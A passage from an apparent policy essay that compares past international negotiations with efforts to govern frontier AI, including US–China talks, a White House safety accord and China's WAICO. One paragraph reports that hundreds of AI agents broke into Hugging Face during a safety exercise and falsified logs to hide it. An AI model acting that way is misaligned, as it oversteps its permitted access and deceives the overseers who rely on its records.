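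Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop asked for travel funding and visa help for the Geneva summit, a role in setting its agenda, and a public register of who is responsible for each commitment and by when. But the Swiss budget is only about six million francs, and sponsors are to cover some of it. Sponsors' contributions are not allowed to influence the summit's direction, agenda or political results, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. That rule will be easier to judge once the Swiss publish the lists of sponsors and speakers together.

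In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to track progress on the commitments made at all the summits. This would do part of the job of a secretariat, which the summits lack. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016, and several of the commitments it would track are theirs.

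## What the cases share and what carries over to frontier AI

The twelve negotiations and dialogues below differ in subject, size and result, but a small group prepared each of them.

| Case | Convener | Mandate | Decision rule | Stance of the powerful states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute, 1953–56 | United States with seven, later eleven, other governments | Their own initiative | Two thirds to change the draft | US led; Soviet Union joined late | Agency with inspectors for the projects it assists |
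| Pugwash, from 1957 | Private scientists | None | None | Moscow controlled its scientists' travel; Washington let its own attend | Ideas that reached governments |
| Stockholm, 1968–72 | Sweden, then Strong's secretariat | General Assembly resolution | Votes and acclamation | US supportive; Soviet bloc absent | Non-binding declaration and plan; UNEP |
| Montreal Protocol, 1985–87 | UNEP under Tolba | Resolution of the Vienna conference | In practice, agreement among the main producers | US wanted deep cuts; Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union wanted less | Binding cuts |
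| Biosafety, 1999–2000 | Juan Mayr of Colombia | Biodiversity convention | In practice, consensus | US and other grain exporters resisted, then settled | Failure, then a binding protocol |
| Climate, 2009–10 | Denmark, then Mexico | Climate convention | Consensus | Accepted the substance both times | Accord only "noted", then agreements adopted |
| Landmines, 1996–97 | Canada and a core group | None from the UN | Two thirds | US, Russia and China stayed out | Binding ban without them |
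| Autonomous weapons, 2014–26 | Chairs of the CCW expert group | Decisions of CCW members | Consensus | Russia opposed a treaty; US wanted a non-binding text | Two more years to "elaborate" an instrument |
| OECD AI principles, 2018–19 | OECD staff | Committee of governments | Agreement of the members | US supported them | Non-binding principles |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2019–24 | Chair and secretariat | Decision of member governments | Members decide; US had no vote | US and European Commission dominated | Treaty, not yet in force |
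| AI summits, 2023–26 | Host governments | None | Each government signs or declines | China signed at Bletchley; US refused in Paris | Voluntary declarations and company promises |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2024–26 | Secretary-General's office, then pairs of ambassadors | General Assembly | No vote on the resolution; a vote on the panel's members | US voted against the members | Scientific panel and yearly meeting; no agreed text yet |

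Only the Montreal Protocol put firm limits on a major industry inside the strongest participating state, the United States, which had asked for deeper cuts than it got. The IAEA statute, the landmine ban and the Council of Europe's convention left the strongest states or their companies largely unrestricted.

An effective agreement on frontier AI would have to do what the ozone treaty did. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to the UN panel's figures reported by Brookings, so most of the activity that an agreement would limit takes place in two countries.

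Twelve cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since several often changed at once, but they can show which conditions organisers managed without.

### The consent of Washington and Beijing

Organisers have sometimes succeeded without the most powerful states, as in the Ottawa process on landmines. At the Copenhagen climate conference, those states agreed on an accord, but the conference did not adopt it. Still, no organiser in these cases got a powerful state to accept binding limits on its own conduct against its will.

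American policy on frontier AI relies mostly on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a scheme under which developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. According to Brookings, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet in November he also said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He may see no contradiction, since two leaders can reach an understanding without an international regulator.

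At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to start talks about AI. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), the talks excluded American controls on chip exports, and Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal.

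Five days later the White House announced the alert channel and a regular dialogue. China confirmed both the next day in nearly identical words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The main difference was the name of the dialogue, which Washington called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called the AI Dialogue. The Chinese commerce ministry had already described that month's trade talks as the setting for a first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

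In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Keeping chips out of the AI talks therefore seems to have protected the talks, at least for now.

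The most specific result from Shenzhen was an agreement between the leaders, reported by Bessent on CNBC, that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In Geneva that same week, the 128 members of the CCW were debating the same subject word by word. Two leaders can settle such a point quickly, but without a text nobody can later check what they meant by Bessent's phrase "major military actions". A similar understanding between Xi and Joe Biden in 2024, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, had led to little further cooperation by May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

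This fits the sceptical view of international organisers. A finance minister made a proposal, and two heads of state announced an agreement within a week, without a secretariat or a neutral chair. Running the alert channel will be harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need dedicated technical staff (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Much of the channel's usefulness would depend on those few people.

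Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### What the companies know

UNEP's comparison of ozone models gave Tolba an information advantage in 1987, but other organisers managed without one. Canada moved the landmine ban out of the CCW by setting a date and inviting other governments. Mexico knew no more about the climate when it hosted the 2010 talks than Denmark had as host in 2009.

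With frontier AI, no secretariat has such an advantage, because the developers hold most of the important knowledge. They decide which tests to run during training, and they see the results first. Governments learn some of this knowledge through agreements. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But Brookings notes that the June executive order gave the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies, and that it is unclear whether the order's 30-day access will serve the center's evaluations.

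An incident channel between governments can't work faster than the companies that supply its information, and those companies do not always know what their own systems are doing. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to reporting that VOA cites. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July.

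The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals with this problem by asking companies to check themselves more thoroughly. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers:

- controls that monitor a model during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop it from hacking other systems
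- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The third layer could make a difference, because an auditor who sees inside several companies would learn things that no government or UN panel knows now. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The auditors report to the company's own board. Two auditors using different tests on different models could both be satisfied, and no one could compare their findings, which is the problem UNEP solved for ozone.

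The companies also promised to meet and "establish standards and best practices". The accord includes a statement that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later, according to the extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress does so, it will probably start from whatever the six companies have written by then. They would have the advantage of having written the first draft, as Sweden did at Stockholm and the eight-state drafting group did at the IAEA, and they know far more than anyone who might want to change the text.

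### Forty-two months

The General Assembly voted in December 1968 to hold the Stockholm conference, which opened in June 1972. Those 42 months left time for the national reports and the Founex seminar.

The UN's scientific panel estimates that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles every four to seven months. The Assembly's vote and the opening session are 42 months apart, which allows six doublings at the slower rate and 10.5 at the faster one. If a system could complete a one-hour task at the time of the vote, the slower rate would bring that to 64 hours by the opening session. The faster rate would bring it to about 1,450 hours, or 36 working weeks, which is more than twenty times as long.

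The measure has further weaknesses. It describes how long a task would take a skilled person, and the AI usually needs to succeed only half the time. Most of the tasks are in software and have a clear right answer, unlike arranging a compromise between ministries. METR, an American research group known for this measure, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so 36 weeks is far beyond anything tested. The trend may also slow, and a system that works on its own for ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous.

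Even at the slower rate, though, the background papers for a conference prepared like Stockholm would describe systems that were no longer in use when it opened. Faster preparation is possible. The Ottawa process took fourteen months, or three and a half doublings at the faster rate, and the Bletchley organisers had less than twelve weeks. But Canada could move quickly because it admitted only supporters to the decisive talks, and Britain could because its guests had to agree on little. The preparation time for Stockholm went largely into winning over governments that were suspicious of the whole subject.

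Governments can agree on a procedure for revising limits rather than on fixed numbers. The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, but it required regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened the limits three years later. An AI agreement could let a small technical committee revise the agreement's tests and thresholds every few months. Governments would have to trust the committee a good deal, because it could change what companies have to do without a new negotiation.

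Slowing development would also gain time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. The accord their companies signed 17 days after the essay covers outside evaluation, but none of its four layers deals with speed. The American government wants the opposite of a slowdown. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous foreign models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Others in Washington would go much further than Amodei, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants advanced development paused and superintelligence banned.

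If companies did agree to slow down, diplomats would have more time only as long as every leading developer kept to the agreement. A company would have a strong reason to leave if it suspected a rival of cheating or believed that a Chinese rival was outside the agreement.

### Who would trust the convener

Trust helped Mexico at Cancún and Strong in his dealings with developing countries. The IAEA negotiations are a partial exception. The Soviet Union distrusted the American organisers throughout, but it joined the drafting group because it had more to gain inside than outside.

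China has become a convener. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No G7 or EU country signed. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that the number of founding members has since risen to 38 and that China was the first to ratify.

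The organisation's stated aims are broad enough for almost any government to accept. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists them as beneficial, safe and fair AI that serves all humanity. Members' speeches show more clearly what they want. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for affordable access to models and computing power and condemned technological restrictions, and his delegation proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Xi had criticised the American chip controls in July, so the host and many of its guests share a grievance.

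The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. This is plausible, because a ministry that trains its staff in Shanghai, runs a Chinese model and copies a Chinese testing standard may end up following Chinese practice without a treaty. But WAICO has no obvious way to bring in American developers, and its members did not join to restrain Chinese ones.

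The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. The group had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, so a smaller country does not yet have to choose between them. That could change if one of them began to set safety rules.

The UN should be easier for both sides to trust, and Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and opened the Dialogue in Geneva. But the American vote against the scientific panel's members suggests that universal membership is not enough to win Washington's trust, and may even reduce it. A smaller state on decent terms with both countries might do better, as Mexico did in 2010. Switzerland will have an opportunity at the summit in June 2027, although hosting a summit is much easier than writing a text that Washington and Beijing will accept.

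### Getting the right people into one room

Tolba's small group in 1987 included most of the governments whose industries would have to cut production. The landmine treaty, by contrast, helped its members even though the countries with the largest armies did not join. Companies had no seat in the Strasbourg drafting group, but the American delegation defended their interests.

Frontier AI is closer to the ozone case, because a model released by one company is available almost everywhere within days. So far, nobody has brought the necessary participants together to negotiate a single text. The White House accord covers six companies, none of them Chinese, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it. The US–China dialogue is between governments. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian, but China did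 not take part. The UN Dialogue was open to everyone, but Washington sent a White House adviser to read a statement, and there was no text to negotiate.

Open-weight models make the problem harder because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter them. Chinese companies release many of the most capable ones. Every operator who downloads a copy would have to comply with a safety rule, and no convener can invite them all. An agreement would have to take effect before release, which again means including the developers and their governments in the negotiations.

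### Paying for the years afterwards

Of all the conditions, the need for sustained support has perhaps the fewest exceptions. The ozone treaty had panels and regular meetings to keep it going, while shortages of money held back Stockholm's monitoring system and the CCW's talks. Even the landmine treaty, which began as an improvised campaign, needed decades of reporting and regular meetings of its members.

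Follow-up on frontier AI is limited. Participants in a July 2026 discussion at Brookings pointed out that the General Assembly had given the scientific panel three years but authorised only one more Dialogue. G7 digital ministers updated the OECD's reporting framework for AI companies in May 2026, but the texts G7 leaders adopted at Évian a few weeks later did not mention it. The White House accord leaves follow-up to each company's board.

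WAICO may end up with the most secure finances, since the Chinese government wants it to succeed and is running it for now. But a body that depends on either China or the United States for money will have trouble winning the other's trust. Contributions from many governments would avoid this problem, though UNEP's experience shows how easily large donors can then threaten to stop paying.

### Whether small teams matter more or less

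Small teams may well matter more in AI than they did in earlier negotiations, because few foreign ministries employ anyone who can judge a frontier model, and the subject changes faster than they can hire. A diplomat who has two weeks to comment on a text about model evaluation will probably accept most of what a competent drafter has written, much as negotiators in Strasbourg and Brussels borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system.

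Governments lack useful information about frontier AI, so the first of Moravcsik's two conditions is met. The second generally is not, because a secretariat in Geneva or New York usually lacks that information too. The people who have it work for the developers and, to a lesser extent, for the British and American testing institutes. If a small group shapes the rules on frontier AI because of what it knows, it is more likely to be a working group of company engineers than a team of international civil servants.

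The opposite argument is that two governments and perhaps ten companies could settle most questions about frontier AI among themselves, and they have little need of a broker to bring them together. Bessent, for example, did not need a secretariat in September. A skilled chair can save a deal when confusion or resentment is keeping 150 governments from agreeing, as Espinosa did, but can do much less when one side believes it is winning and wants to stay ahead.

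These arguments are about different decisions, and both may be right. Small teams will probably have considerable influence over definitions, test methods, reporting forms and the threshold for an incident alert, because governments have few fixed views on these and someone has to write the first draft. They are unlikely to decide whether the United States or China limits what its companies may build. The ozone case suggests that the first kind of decision can affect the second, since an agreed set of model runs in April 1987 made it harder to resist limits that September, although the strongest government already wanted limits.

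### An agency or a coalition

Many people have proposed an IAEA for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier developers, and that countries without certification be unable to import advanced chips. This copies the part of the IAEA's bargain that worked, in which states accepted inspection because they wanted something in return.

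The countries with the most dangerous capabilities want the least from such an agency. In 1956 the United States and the Soviet Union supported strict safeguards largely because these would apply to other countries. An AI agency built that way would inspect Brazil and Kazakhstan but not California or Beijing. The offer of chips may also be losing its appeal to China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, as they tried to build their own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought they were years behind, but he defends the controls and would be expected to say so.

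Inspection would be harder too. An inspector can weigh uranium and count large data centres, but a stolen copy of a model fits on a few disks, and better software can reduce the number of chips a given capability requires. Counting data centres would still be useful, because for now the largest training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity.

A modest agency might be possible sooner. It could collect incident reports and help countries run the same tests, and governments could widen its powers if it earned their confidence. The IAEA grew this way. Its inspectors gained access to all the nuclear material of most countries only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which came twelve years after the agency's statute. AI developers and governments will probably not have that long.

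A coalition of willing states could start without waiting for the United States or China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours several small coalitions, some pooling computing power and others writing common standards on subjects such as deepfake detection. It also takes up a Costa Rican suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that regulators in other countries can read and use. It accepts that none of this could bind the United States or China.

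Like the landmine core group, such a coalition would benefit its members even if the great powers stayed away. For example, a regulator in Nairobi can act on a usable incident report from Madrid the same day. A coalition with a large enough market could also refuse models that had not passed the common tests, which is roughly what the EU has been trying to do alone. But even the EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months in 2026, and a group of smaller economies would find it harder to keep an American company's product out. Members would also remain exposed to accidents and attacks involving models they had refused.

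The two proposals can be combined. A coalition could try out the tests and reporting forms for a few years, and an agency or the US–China channel could then take them over. Triolo's dedicated technical staff, for example, will need a definition of a serious incident, and they could adopt the coalition's.

### Who holds the organisers to account

Almost none of the people who prepare these agreements are elected to do so, and the public seldom learns their names. They choose the experts, guests and first drafts. Guterres's staff, for example, drew up the list for the scientific panel, and British officials drew up the guest list for Bletchley. If organisers are as influential as their admirers claim, it is a serious objection that they are unelected and little known, and the admirers can't answer it by saying that the organisers only did the paperwork.

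The usual reply to concerns about secretariats' influence, that governments can always refuse, is good for treaties such as the Montreal Protocol and the Council of Europe's convention but poor for frontier AI. A treaty binds a country only after that country has ratified it, in most democracies with a vote in parliament. Most frontier AI commitments so far are voluntary and take effect without any vote. Congress had no part in the White House accord, and no legislature approved the promises that companies made in Seoul. Small delegations may also see a text too late to change it, so their only choice is to refuse it.

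Elected leaders do not fully solve the problem either. An American president answers to American voters for decisions about models that people use everywhere. Guterres made a version of this argument in Shanghai when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The setting was a poor one for the argument, since he was launching an organisation led by one country whose government does not face competitive elections, but that does little to weaken the argument itself.

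Some remedies require little effort. Organisers can publish who pays them and who wrote the first draft, and the UN already requires members of its panel to disclose their interests. Organisers can also publish successive drafts, as the Council of Europe and the UN did. Recording which government asked for each change would be better still, though diplomats would resist it.

Governments would speak less frankly if every meeting were open. But most delegates at Copenhagen had only hours to consider what a closed meeting had produced. Organisers who want to keep some meetings private should therefore at least release the text early enough for absent governments, legislators and the public to object. The leaders' Shenzhen understanding on military AI does not meet even this minimum, because there is no text to release.
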